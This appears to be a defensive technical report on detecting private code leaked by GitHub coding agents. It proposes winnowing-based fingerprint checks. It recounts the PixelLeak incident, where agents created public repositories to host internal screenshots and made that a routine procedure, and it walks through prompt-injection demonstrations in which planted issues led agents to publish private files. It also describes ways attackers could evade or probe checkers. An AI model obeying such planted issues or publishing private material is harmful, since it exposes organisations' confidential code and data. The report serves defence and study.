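# Checking what coding agents post in public against private code

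## How can a coding agent publish private code?

A coding agent is a language model that reads software repositories and acts on them through tools, for example by posting comments or opening pull requests. A repository holds a project's files and their history. On GitHub, the most widely used host, the owner makes each repository either public, so anyone can read it, or private, and many organisations have both. People discuss a project in issues, which are threads for bug reports and requests, and propose changes to its code in pull requests, which others review before the changes are added.

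Agents increasingly do this work with nobody watching. GitHub's product for this, Agentic Workflows, has been generally available on free and paid accounts since 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, lists issue triage, test writing and documentation updates among its uses. A maintainer describes the agent's task in plain English, and the product turns that description into a job that GitHub runs whenever a chosen event occurs in the repository, such as someone opening an issue.

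### One credential for private and public repositories

An agent reaches GitHub with a token, a string that GitHub accepts in place of a password. Xebia's *Be Careful Using GitHub PAT With Repo Scope* explains that a "classic" personal access token covers its owner's whole account. With the scope that covers repositories, it lets an agent read the private repositories its owner can read and write in the public ones. GitHub also issues narrower tokens that work only for named repositories, and an organisation that gave every agent one of those would have a much lower risk of leaking private code.

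But some tasks require an agent to work across repositories. GitHub has described how the Aspire team uses an agent to turn merged product changes into pull requests for the documentation. If a company with private product code and public documentation did the same, its agent would routinely read private files and write in public.

In this report, a post is any text that the agent is about to make public. It may be a comment, an issue, a pull request description, a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change) or a diff (the line-by-line record of a proposed code change, with its added, removed and unchanged context lines). The agent usually works on one repository, the task repository, but it can post elsewhere. Any GitHub user can open an issue on a public repository that someone else owns. GMO Flatt Security points out that an automated app can also use its token to create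 issues and pull requests on public repositories where nobody has installed the app.

An agent can publish private code in a GitHub comment even when its network access is restricted. Operators commonly run agents behind a firewall that permits traffic only to listed domains, which stops an agent from sending files to a stranger's server. But the agent needs GitHub to do its work, and anyone can read a public comment there by loading the page. In Agentic Workflows, the agent proposes a comment and a separate job with its own write permission publishes it. This separation limits the kinds and number of actions the agent can take, but the agent still chooses the comment's wording. The separation is also only a default. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), it does not cover workflows with direct write permissions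 or custom jobs.

### Prompt injection and data loss prevention

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because the agent receives its instructions and the content it reads in the same form. Microsoft (2026) contrasts GitHub's older automation, which ran fixed scripts, with agent workflows, in which natural language can count as an instruction. Security researchers often compare the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on web applications in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed that by keeping data and commands separate. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) doubts that the same fix would work for agents, since an agent that answers issues is meant to act on what people write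 in them.

Data loss prevention, or DLP, is software that inspects outgoing data and blocks or reports what looks confidential. Some confidential data has a recognisable shape: a credit card number has a fixed length and a check digit, and many access keys begin with a known prefix. Private source code has no such shape. It looks like public source code, so the software can recognise it only by comparing a post with the code that the organisation wants to protect, its private corpus. The comparison happens after the agent has written the post and before anyone else can read it, and it makes no difference to the comparison why the agent wrote what it did. (A rival approach ignores the wording and attaches secrecy labels, tags that record which private sources an agent has read.)

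### Two demonstrations

The first well-known demonstration came in May 2025, when Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and GitHub's server gives a model tools for reading and writing on GitHub. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a demonstration account with a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private repositories, which held personal projects and details about the account's user.

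Researchers playing the attacker opened an issue on the public Pacman repository. The issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, said that the project's author was not widely recognised and proposed reading the README, the introductory file, of every repository the author had, and adding a chapter. Then, playing the user, the researchers asked Claude 4 Opus only to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, then the private repositories, and opened a pull request on the Pacman repository. The pull request named a private project, Jupiter Star, and gave the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

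The user could have stopped this attack, because Claude Desktop, the application in which the agent ran, asks by default for confirmation of each tool call. But Invariant Labs observes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop looking. GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the server had not malfunctioned. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product can enforce and that would have stopped this attack. Invariant claims that the rule preserves full functionality, but it would restrict agents that need to work in more than one repository, such as the Aspire team's.

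No user was present in the second demonstration. On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed a flaw it named GitLost in Agentic Workflows, which was then in preview. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. It had the agent read the issue's title and body and post a comment in reply, and it ran with read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, so no outside organisation lost data.

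The planted issue looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the issue and the workflow's files. The issue's three numbered items were a point about the colour of a login page, a question about what the public repository's README contained, and the same question about a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched both files and answered everything in one public comment. The private README held only a heading and three words of text, so nothing of value leaked, but a longer file would have been published the same way.

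Much of the configuration was careful. The agent's GitHub token was read-only, it could propose only a single comment, and a firewall was running. But the settings allowed that comment to contain anything. GitHub's automated threat detection job, which examines proposed output before publication, let the comment through. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model's guardrails blocked the plain request but allowed it after a small change in phrasing. No step compared the comment with the private repository that half of it came from.

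Several developers responded that Noma had found no vulnerability. The workflow file requested read access only to its own repository, and the agent could reach the private one because the researchers had manually created a broader token and supplied it. One critic noted on the demonstration issue that GitHub advises users in its documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Another, on the forum Hacker News, compared the set-up to running strangers' code in a job that holds one's passwords. mcp.directory accepts these facts but argues that a demonstration has to create the condition it demonstrates, and that the important question is how many real organisations have given a broad token to an agent that answers public issues. It guesses that some have but gives no count.

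The critics are right about the cause, and their remedy is the best one when the agent's task allows it. But it does not help an organisation whose agent needs to read several repositories, and it depends on every developer choosing a narrow token over a more convenient broad one. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma recommends restricting what agents can post publicly, as well as giving them minimal permissions. Noma also suggested that GitHub add a warning to its documentation. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not done so.

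### Leaks without an attacker

Both demonstrations needed someone to plant an instruction. Agents have also published private material in real incidents where nobody tried to make them do so. *PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published in September 2026, documents more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. The cases Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to prove that a visual change worked. Reviewers expect screenshots in a pull request, but GitHub's image upload is designed for people using a web browser, and agents work from a command line. The agents therefore put the pictures in a public repository and linked to them.

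Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a private Minesweeper project. In its recorded reasoning, the agent worked through the technical obstacle correctly and concluded that a new public repository was the only way to satisfy its instructions. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents wrote down the workaround within a week as a standard procedure for every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

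Comparing text with code would have missed the images. Scanning the organisation's public repositories would also miss the 93% of cases in which the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the organisation's GitHub account. To cover those cases, a check has to examine what the agent posts before it reaches GitHub.

Private text can also become public by accident. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports on the security company Apiiro's investigation of the command approvals that Claude Code saves when a developer tells it not to ask again. Some of the saved commands contained credentials, and the approvals ended up in public repositories. Apiiro counted 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 of them, including database passwords and keys to online services. Ordinary scanners can look for credentials like these because they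 have a recognizable format. Neither investigation concerned an agent that pasted a private repository's source code into a comment on another project, although the PixelLeak agents had the access and habits needed to make that mistake.

### Three forms of leak

Suppose a private repository contains a function that decides which customers get a discount. An agent can publish the function by copying all or most of its lines into a comment or a diff. It can also publish a rewritten version, with the variables renamed, the steps reordered, or the whole function translated from Python into Go. Or it can describe the function in prose, for example by saying that customers get 12% off after their third order unless they have returned something in the past 90 days. A competitor would learn the rule from any of the three, but only the copied version shares long runs of characters with the private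 file.

GitLost was a leak of copied text. The pull request in Invariant's demonstration restated facts from private files in new text about the author, so it was closer to a description. The feature summaries in the PixelLeak case were descriptions. None of these incidents involved rewritten code, but an attacker who can plant a request for a file can just as easily request a translation of it.

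What a comparison can catch therefore depends on whether an attacker is involved. An agent that leaks by mistake has no reason to disguise the code, so a private function it pastes into a public diff will probably be unchanged. The agent may still describe private code in its own words, since pull request descriptions and issue comments consist largely of such descriptions. An attacker who knows or suspects that a check is running will ask the agent for whichever form the check is least likely to detect.

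## What do the checks now in use compare?

Several products inspect what coding agents and employees send out, and some can block it. Most look for a type of content, such as passwords or source code in general. A few store fingerprints of a particular company's code (short values computed from passages of it), but they use them to find copies that are already public.

### Credentials with a known format

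A secret scanner looks for credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to accounts or services. GitHub's version includes push protection, which blocks code uploads that contain them. In August 2025 GitHub extended this protection to agents by having its hosted MCP server scan the input of every tool call involving a public repository. GitHub presented the change as a defence against prompt injection, in which planted instructions can get an agent to paste an access token into a tool call.

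The scan is free and on by default for public repositories. GitHub now also applies it by default to private repositories that have Advanced Security, a paid package, even if their owners haven't turned on push protection. When the server finds a credential, it blocks the call and returns an explanation, so the agent can remove the credential and try again. If the repository or the user's account has push protection, the user can bypass the block.

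GitHub's secret scanner compares text with a list of patterns. *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 for credentials from particular providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Stripe, and ten generic ones for things like private encryption keys and database addresses that include a password. Each pattern is a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. For example, the identifier of a long-term Amazon access key is "AKIA" followed by sixteen capital letters or digits, and very little else has that form. Passwords have no fixed form, so GitHub uses an AI model to find them.

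Even with formats this distinctive, GitHub's push protection covers only the most recent versions of a provider's tokens. GitHub leaves out older formats because they more often match harmless strings, and a false match stops somebody's work.

The private function that decides which customers get a discount might contain the line `if orders > 3 and days_since_return > 90: price *= 0.88`. None of GitHub's patterns matches this line, and a better pattern would not help, because the same line could appear in a public tutorial. The line is confidential only because the company keeps it in a private repository, and a scanner that reads only the post cannot detect that. When GitHub launched the feature, it warned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". "Secret" here means a credential, so a private function counts as non-secret.

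An organisation can add its own patterns. GitHub's *Custom patterns* explains that these are also regular expressions, and that push protection can block what they match. To catch some code leaks, a company could write a pattern for its internal hostnames or for the copyright notice at the top of its private files. A pattern for "Jupiter Star" would match the pull request in Invariant Labs' demonstration, which named that private project. But somebody has to think of each string in advance, and most passages of private code contain none of them.

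Since March 2026, an agent can also run the scanner when its user asks it to check the current changes for secrets before saving them to the project's history (GitHub, 2026). The scanner returns the location of anything it finds. This helps developers who want to avoid mistakes, but an agent following an attacker's instructions has no reason to run it.

### A model that reads the proposed post

GitHub Agentic Workflows has another check, in which a language model reads what the agent wants to publish. The agent saves its proposed comments, issues and code changes to files. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, one step removes credentials from the files, and the threat detection job then examines them before the publishing jobs can act on them.

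According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job works from the workflow's prompt (the maintainer's instructions to the agent), the proposed posts and the patch, a file that holds the proposed diff. By default it sends them to the same AI engine that did the work, with different instructions. The model answers true or false to each of three questions, and may add reasons:

- Does the output show signs of prompt injection?
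- Does it leak a secret, such as an API key, a token or a password?
- Does the patch add a vulnerability, a backdoor or something else suspicious?

A single "true" makes the workflow fail, and GitHub publishes nothing. According to the documentation, the workflow also stops if the detection job breaks down, for instance because of a network fault.

Private code without credentials is not a leaked secret in this sense. GitHub's draft specification for the detector requires only these three categories but permits others. It also recommends a quick first pass by a model without tools, which can clear a post when all three answers are "false". That pass could clear a comment that contains the discount function and nothing suspicious.

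The model might still detect a problem, because it has the workflow's prompt and could flag a comment unrelated to the task. In GitLost, however, the task was to reply to an issue, and the comment that exposed the private README was a reply to that issue. The model would have needed to compare the comment with the private file to identify the leak reliably.

GitHub's detector has no means of comparing an agent's posts with private code. *gh-aw-threat-detection*, the guide to the detector's code, lists several optional inputs, such as the agent's stored notes and information about how the prompt was put together, but no private corpus. The detector works only on saved files and cannot access the live repositories. The draft specification also allows it only the credentials it needs to run the model and recommends cutting off its network access.

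Letting the detector read private code would be risky, because it is a language model that also reads text an attacker may have influenced. The attacker could try to make it repeat the code, and its output can become public. When the detector returns a warning about a proposed pull request, GitHub opens the pull request and attaches a review that includes the detector's reason.

If a check gives a warning, which is milder than a finding of a threat, GitHub lets the post go ahead but requires a person to review it before merging, the step that adds a proposed change to the project. This is sensible for faulty code, which does little harm until somebody merges it. But the review comes too late to prevent a leak, because anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as it is open.

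GitHub describes the detector as advisory and tells users not to treat a "safe" result as a guarantee. Maintainers can add to the model's instructions, and one of GitHub's examples is an instruction to look for references to internal infrastructure addresses. A maintainer could also instruct the model to flag code that seems to come from another repository, but its answer would be a guess based on the style and names in the code.

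The publishing jobs run further checks. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026, version of 1 October) requires them to validate the format of each proposed action, count the actions, clean up unsafe text and links, and confirm that the target repository is permitted. None of these checks involves reading private code. The specification lists public exposure of private data as a threat and addresses it mainly with a default rule that restricts workflows handling private data from sending output to public places. The rule depends on the post's destination, not its content. A workflow's author can switch the rule off unless the workflow is compiled in strict mode.

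### Adding a comparison to the detection job

An organisation could add the missing comparison to the threat detection job as a step that compares the proposed posts with an index of private code. Workflow authors can run their own steps before or after the model's analysis, or in place of it. These steps can read the prompt, the proposed posts and the patch, and a step that fails prevents publication. GitHub's examples run TruffleHog, which looks for credentials, Semgrep, which analyses code for security flaws, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

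The organisation would have to supply and protect that index. It would also have to control what the step logs, because anyone who can read a public repository can read its workflow logs. A step that printed the passage it had matched would publish that passage even while blocking the post.

It would also have to test the step with posts that should fail. GitHub's short Llama Guard example, for instance, lets a post through if the classifier's answer contains the word "safe". Llama Guard's answer for harmful text is "unsafe", which also contains "safe", so that answer never causes the step to block a post.

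### Detectors that recognise source code

Companies also buy DLP software that inspects traffic leaving their networks. Much of it can detect source code in that traffic. Cloudflare's *Detect source code leaks with Data Loss Prevention* (2025) announced ready-made checks that use natural language processing to identify code in twelve programming languages. Cisco (2024) describes a product in which a language model sorts documents by type, including patent applications, merger agreements and source code in more than twenty languages.

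Cisco's software sits between a company's devices and the internet. It passes each document to a scanner, which classifies it. If the administrator has chosen to protect that type of document, the software blocks the transfer and tells the user why. A second mode searches the company's cloud storage for poorly protected documents and can remove public access to them.

Cisco argues that a language model does this better than the older keyword search because it uses the surrounding text. A search for patent numbers, for example, also turns up maths problems and transaction identifiers. The company claims very high accuracy and a very low false positive rate, but gives no figures and describes no test. Cloudflare's announcement has no accuracy figures either.

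These products would not be suitable for checking a coding agent's posts even if their figures were good. Cisco's main example is an engineer who pastes code into a public chatbot. Some employers forbid this altogether, and a detector of source code is enough to enforce that rule. But an agent that works on a public repository is supposed to publish source code. The detector would flag nearly every diff the agent proposed, whether it leaked a private function or fixed an ordinary bug.

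The company's gateway may not receive the post. Agentic Workflows normally run on GitHub's machines, so unless the company provides its own, the agent's comment goes from one part of GitHub to another without crossing the company's network.

Cisco mentions in an endnote that its product still includes older techniques, including indexed document matching. In DLP software, this usually means comparing outgoing content with an index of documents that the customer has registered as confidential. This could in principle recognise a private function, but an administrator has to set it up, and Cisco's paper does not describe how it works or how well it handles code.

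### Searching for copies after publication

Some products search for copies of one company's own code. BigID, a data security company, builds a fingerprint from function names, variable structure, syntax patterns and keywords that the customer supplies. Its software uses the search functions of GitHub, GitLab and other hosts to find possible copies, then inspects each one more closely before raising an alert. Cycode's *Intellectual Property Leakage* describes a similar product, which fingerprints private repositories and continuously scans public repositories and code-sharing sites for matches.

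BigID claims its product finds code even after someone has renamed, restructured or partly changed it, but gives no test results to support this. Cycode gives no detection or false positive rate for its own matching.

Both companies describe searches for code that is already public. Unlike a check on the agent's posts, these searches can find a leak however it happened, including one in a repository the company does not control. But a search of repository files can miss a leak in a comment, because GitHub stores comments separately.

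The delay in finding leaks is a more serious limitation. Cycode warns that automated scrapers find newly exposed repositories within minutes. A company that finds a leaked password an hour later can make it useless by replacing it. But if the leak is its pricing algorithm, deleting the post won't remove the copies or undo what competitors have learned.

### Copilot's filter for public code

By default, none of these products, from Cloudflare, Cisco, BigID, Cycode or GitHub, compares what an agent is about to post publicly with the owner's private code. GitHub does compare a language model's output with a very large body of public code.

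Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, sometimes suggests code that matches code in a public repository. A developer who uses the suggestion may then have to credit the original or comply with its licence. In June 2022 GitHub introduced an optional filter that blocked suggestions of 150 characters or more if they matched public code, ignoring differences in spacing (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

The length of code compared has stayed about the same. GitHub now compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters or roughly four lines, with an index of all public repositories on its site. If the user or the organisation has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards a matching suggestion. If they allow matches, Copilot links to the matching files and names any licence it has found. Some Copilot products have no blocking mode and only provide the links. For Copilot's cloud agent, which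 works in the background, the links appear in the session log.

The size of a private corpus probably need not be an obstacle. The filter searches GitHub's public index as part of an everyday product, and few companies own anything close to that much code.

The same filter would still need several changes to check for private code. Its current index leaves out private repositories, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. An old index does little harm for crediting public code, but a company's newest code may be its most sensitive, and an index that old would not contain it. The filter would also miss short leaks, such as the private README in GitLost, which was far shorter than 150 characters.

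A further difficulty is that a match does not establish that Copilot took the code from the matching file. To test the feature, GitHub suggests that developers ask Copilot for FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise that prints a series of numbers and replaces some of them with words. Copilot usually writes a common solution, and a sample log entry lists two public files that match it, one under the GPL licence and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. A developer who sees the two links can judge whether they matter, but a check that blocked posts automatically would have to separate important matches from unimportant ones without a developer's help. Private repositories contain plenty of equally common code, so the same problem would arise there.

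GitHub reports that fewer than one in a hundred Copilot suggestions typically match public code. But when an agent's posts are checked against a private corpus that includes the task repository, almost every diff will match, because the unchanged context lines in a diff are copied from that repository.

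## How does a fingerprint match a post to a private repository?

Programming teachers can find copied code with MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity), an online service running since 1997 that reports the passages two students' assignments share. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) explains how MOSS does this without comparing every pair of files.

The same method could check an agent's posts. The organisation would build an index in advance of hashes, which are numbers computed from short passages of its private corpus. When an agent proposed a post, the checker would compute the post's hashes in the same way and look them up in the index.

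### From text to hashes

Code in a comment usually appears between two lines of backticks, but an agent can also paste it into a sentence, so it is safer for the checker to process the whole post. Ordinary English rarely shares ten words in a row with a private file, and when it does, the agent may have copied private documentation.

Next, the checker normalises the text by removing differences that should not prevent a match, such as those in spacing and capitalisation. It then splits the text into tokens, which are names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks. The discount rule `if orders > 3 and days_since_return > 90: price *= 0.88` has twelve tokens.

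A checker could go further and parse the code to work out its grammatical structure, but the snippets in public comments are often fragments that don't parse. *ReDeBug*, by Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, avoids parsing for a different reason. It searches whole Linux distributions for copies of code with known security flaws, and a reliable parser for every language in a distribution is very hard to write. Instead, it mostly just removes code comments and extra spacing and converts letters to lower case. A leak check should keep the code comments, because a programmer's note on why a discount exists may reveal more than the code does.

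A k-gram is a run of k consecutive tokens. With k = 10, the first k-gram of the discount rule runs from `if` to `price`, the second from `orders` to `*=`, and the third from the first `>` to `0.88`. A text of n tokens has n − k + 1 k-grams, nearly as many as it has tokens.

A hash function turns each k-gram into a number of fixed length. Identical k-grams always give the same number, and different ones almost never do if the numbers are long enough. One common function treats the tokens as numbers c1 to ck and combines them using a fixed base b:

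`H = c1·b^(k−1) + c2·b^(k−2) + … + ck`

The program moves one token along by subtracting the first term, multiplying the rest by b and adding the new token. This takes the same few operations for any k. When Schleimer and colleagues processed web pages in k-grams of 50 characters, computing each hash from scratch made the program more than four times slower.

### Winnowing

An index of every hash can be larger than the original text, so MOSS keeps only some of them as the document's fingerprints. It must choose them consistently, because if it kept one hash from the private copy of a passage and a different one from the posted copy, it would miss the match. Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work, because one token added at the top of a file shifts the position of everything after it.

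An older method keeps the hashes that are divisible by some number p. The selection doesn't depend on position, but it can leave long gaps between fingerprints. In half a million web pages, with p = 50, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without a fingerprint.

Winnowing slides a window along the sequence of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost, if there is a tie). For example, if the hashes are 51, 12, 73, 40, 66, 25 and 88, and the window holds four, there are four windows. The smallest hash is 12 in the first two and 25 in the last two, so winnowing keeps two of the seven hashes.

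The user sets two thresholds. The noise threshold, k, is the number of tokens each hash covers, so a shared run of fewer than k tokens cannot produce a match. The guarantee threshold, t, is the length at which the method is certain to catch a shared run. This requires a window of w = t − k + 1 hashes.

The method finds any run of t or more tokens that occurs in both a private file and a post. A run of t tokens contains t − k + 1 k-grams, exactly enough to fill one window, so the same window of hashes occurs in both texts. The method picks the smallest hash in the window without using anything outside it, so it picks the same fingerprint in both. A longer run contains at least one such window.

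A similar argument gives the expected number of fingerprints. When the window moves one step, its old and new positions together cover w + 1 hashes. The step adds a fingerprint only if the smallest of these hashes is at one of the two ends. If it is at the left end, it has just left the window and must be replaced, and if it is at the right end, it has just entered. When hashes behave like random numbers, the smallest is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of a new fingerprint is 2/(w + 1). This is the density, the share of hashes that winnowing keeps. On the web pages, Schleimer and colleagues predicted a density of 0.019802 and measured 0.019855.

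The older method, set to keep the same share of hashes, would find no fingerprint in about 13.5% of runs of length t. Schleimer and colleagues also proved that any method that chooses from the window's contents alone must have a density of at least 1.5/(w + 1), so winnowing is fairly close to the best possible.

In highly repetitive text, such as a long table of zeros, every hash is the same, so the rule for ties would keep nearly all of them. To avoid this, MOSS uses a variant of the rule that, where possible, chooses a hash it has already kept.

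### The size of the index

If k = 10 and t = 25, the window holds 16 hashes and the density is 2/17, or about 0.118. A private corpus of 50 million tokens would then have about 5.9 million fingerprints, which would take up about 47 megabytes at eight bytes each. Recording the file and position of each fingerprint might double that.

Gabel and Su's *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* reports an average of about seven tokens per line across 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. At that average, 50 million tokens are about seven million lines of code, and the guarantee starts at three or four lines. GitHub's Copilot filter for public code compares passages of about the same length.

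The checker needs all eight bytes of each hash. A four-byte hash has only 4.3 billion possible values, and the index would use 5.9 million of them. A post that required 1,000 lookups would produce more than one accidental match on average. With eight bytes, the chance of an accidental match for such a post is less than one in a billion.

Building the index is quick. In 2012, Jang and colleagues processed 2.1 billion lines on an ordinary desktop computer at about 700,000 lines a minute. At that speed, seven million lines would take ten minutes. After that, the organisation would only need to process files as they changed, so the index could include code written the same day.

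An organisation of this size could do without winnowing, which was designed for much larger collections. All 50 million hashes would fit in 400 megabytes, which an ordinary server can hold in memory, and the checker would then catch every shared run of ten tokens or more. Winnowing is still useful with a private corpus because it produces fewer matches on short, common phrases and makes a stolen index less useful to the thief.

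### Snippets shorter than the guarantee

The discount rule has only twelve tokens, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If an agent posted that line alone, its three k-grams would not fill a window of 16, so a simple implementation might select no fingerprint from it.

The checker can avoid this by winnowing only the private corpus and looking up every k-gram in the post, which takes little compute because posts are short. It then catches a short run whenever the index contains one of the run's k-grams. If hashes behave like random numbers, the chance that a run of m k-grams contains no fingerprint is (w − m)(w − m + 1) / (w(w + 1)), for m up to w. In the example, the checker would catch 33% of copied runs of 12 tokens, 60% of those of 15 tokens, and 89% of those of 20 tokens.

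Below k, it catches nothing, so it would have missed the private README in GitLost. Organisations would need custom patterns for secrets that short.

Lowering k would help only up to a point. Schleimer and colleagues report that every type of document seems to have a sharp threshold for k. Most matches are real copies when k is above the threshold, but many obvious false matches appear when k is slightly below it. They base this on looking through MOSS's results, not on a formal experiment. An organisation would have to find the threshold by trying different values of k on its own code.

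### Measuring how much of a post matches

The checker then has to decide whether the matches add up to a leak. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined two measures in 1997. Let S(A) be the set of k-grams in document A and S(B) the set in document B. Resemblance is the number of k-grams that the two sets share, divided by the number that occur in either:

`r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|`

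Containment of A in B divides the same overlap by the size of A alone:

`c(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|`

Resemblance is symmetric and works well for finding two versions of the same document, but badly for matching a post, which is usually much shorter than the file it may have come from. Suppose an agent copies 50 tokens from a private file of 5,000 tokens and posts nothing else. The post has 41 k-grams, all of them among the file's 4,991. If no k-gram repeats within the file, the resemblance is 0.8%, about what it might be for two unrelated files, but the containment of the post in the file is 100%.

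Measuring containment also limits how the organisation can build its index. Some systems save space by keeping a fixed number of hashes per document, such as the hundred smallest. That is enough to estimate resemblance, but the hashes kept for a long file may include none from a copied paragraph. Winnowing keeps more fingerprints for longer documents, so every part of a file is represented.

Broder warns that containment estimates for very short documents are error-prone because they rest on few samples. The 50-token post would have about five fingerprints, so a single accidental match would raise its score by about 20 percentage points.

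The other weakness is that containment can miss a short private passage in a long post. If an agent adds a 30-token private passage to a legitimate 3,000-token diff, containment is below 1%, and a rule that blocks posts above, say, 20% would let the post through.

A better trigger is the length of the longest copied passage. MOSS stores the position of each fingerprint, and when neighbouring fingerprints in one document match neighbouring ones in another, it joins them into one longer match. It also groups matches by document. Ten matches scattered over ten private files are probably common phrases, whereas ten in a row from the same file almost certainly come from a copy. A checker could block posts based on the length of the longest match and use containment to rank them for a human reviewer.

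### Ignoring the names of variables

Normalisation can also remove the names that programmers choose. If the checker replaces every variable name with the letter V, the discount rule becomes `if V > 3 and V > 90: V *= 0.88`. A copy that calls the variables `n`, `gap` and `total` turns into exactly the same text, so renaming no longer hides the leak. (Other kinds of rewriting still can.)

But replacing names also makes unrelated code look alike. In Python, the function that sets up a new object often consists of lines such as `self.name = name` and `self.size = size`. Each line has five tokens and becomes `V.V = V` when all names are replaced. Five of these lines make 25 tokens, so the checker would be certain to report a match between any two programs that contain them, even if one describes customers and the other planets. Without the replacement, the two would match only if they used the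 same names in the same order.

The computer scientist Brenda Baker developed a stricter approach, which accepts two passages only if consistent renaming turns one into the other. If one variable appears twice in the original, the copy must use a single variable in both places. Early versions of MOSS did something similar, but Schleimer and colleagues found that replacing all variable names with one constant and raising k by 1 worked just as well. They had students' assignments in mind, though, where a class may hand in a few hundred short programs. Accidental matches have many more chances to occur in a private corpus of millions of lines.

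Jang and colleagues decided against this kind of matching for ReDeBug, which compares code almost exactly. They report that the most accurate looser-matching tool they knew of was wrong in 66 to 74% of its reports, though some of those errors had causes other than matching. ReDeBug had no errors caused by matching, but its stricter comparison may find fewer copies.

An organisation could use both methods, keeping an exact index with k = 10 and a second index without names that requires a much longer match, perhaps ten lines. Accidental copies of an agent's source material would mostly match the first index. The second would catch longer passages in which somebody had changed the names.

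### Reading a diff

Before the checker can compare a diff with anything, it has to strip the mark at the start of each line. In the standard format, this mark is a plus sign for an added line, a minus sign for a removed line, and a space for unchanged context. If the checker left a plus sign at the start of every line, the sign would count as a token and break up every match longer than one line.

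For each part of the diff, it should then rebuild the old version of the code from the context and removed lines, and the new version from the context and added lines. ReDeBug builds only the old version, because it looks for other copies of the faulty code that a patch replaces. The new version is more important for a leak check, because private code that an agent brings in from elsewhere will usually be among the added lines.

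Even a very small diff contains enough context to match the repository it changes. Git, which most projects use to record changes, shows three unchanged lines on either side of a change by default. The old version of a one-line correction is therefore seven lines long, or about 49 tokens. To let such a diff through, the checker needs an exclusion set, a list of text it may ignore.

The checker should still check context and removed lines. An agent can paste a diff from a private repository into a public comment, in which case every line of the diff is private. An attacker could also ask for a private file in the form of a diff, with a space in front of each line so that it looks like context. The checker should treat a line as harmless context only after confirming that it already exists in the public repository.

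Moved files raise a similar problem. When someone moves a file within a repository without changing it, Git can record just the old and new names, leaving no code to check. Other tools show the whole file as removed from one place and added in another, so all of it looks new. A file that an agent copies from a private repository into a public one also looks entirely new in the diff.

The checker must also examine every commit, which is a saved step in the project's history. If an agent adds a private file by mistake and deletes it in the next commit, the overall diff doesn't include the file, but anyone can still read it in the history once the agent publishes both commits.

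Finally, a diff can show the end of a long comment without its beginning, so Jang and colleagues remove fragments of comments from context lines. A leak check can instead treat the marks that open and close comments as ordinary tokens, which lets it keep the comment's text without having to find where the comment began.

### What the index gives away

To protect the whole organisation, the index has to cover repositories that most employees, including the people who run the checker, cannot open. The index contains no readable code, but anyone who has it and knows how it was made can test a guess about the private code by hashing the suspected line and looking for the result in the index.

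Much code is easy to guess. An employee might know the form of the discount rule but not its numbers. The first k-gram contains two of those numbers, the number of orders and the number of days. Trying every combination of 1 to 20 orders and 1 to 365 days requires 7,300 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The employee would also need to know the variable names, unless the index ignores them.

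An index of every k-gram is much more dangerous. Neighbouring k-grams share all but one token, so someone who knows any ten tokens in a file, such as a standard opening, can try every likely eleventh token until one produces a hash in the index. They can then find the twelfth the same way, and so on until they have recovered most of the file. Winnowing makes this harder. In the example, fingerprints are 8.5 tokens apart on average, so they would usually have to guess several tokens at once. But a language model could suggest plausible continuations, and routine code would still be at risk.

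A keyed hash gives better protection because its result also depends on a secret number, the key, and nobody can test a guess without it. The organisation can keep the key in a small separate service that accepts posts and returns only a verdict. Someone who stole the index alone would have only meaningless numbers, but anyone who took over the service could still test guesses.

Outsiders who can influence what an agent posts can also test guesses. An attacker could have the agent try to post a comment with a passage containing a guessed number, then see whether it appears. If the checker blocks the comment, the guess may be right. This is slow because each attempt requires another run of the agent, and the organisation can limit it by stopping an agent after a few blocked posts.

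False alarms can also expose private code, because a reviewer would want to compare the post with the private passage to judge whether the match is serious. If the reviewer isn't allowed to see that passage, the checker can send the case to someone who already has access to the private repository.

### Fuzzy fingerprints

Some organisations might prefer an outside company to run the check. In *Data Leak Detection as a Service*, Shu and Yao (2013) designed a system that lets the company inspect outgoing traffic without receiving the sensitive data. They assume the company follows the procedure honestly but may try to learn what it can. They continued this work with Elisa Bertino in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Sensitive Data Exposure* (2015).

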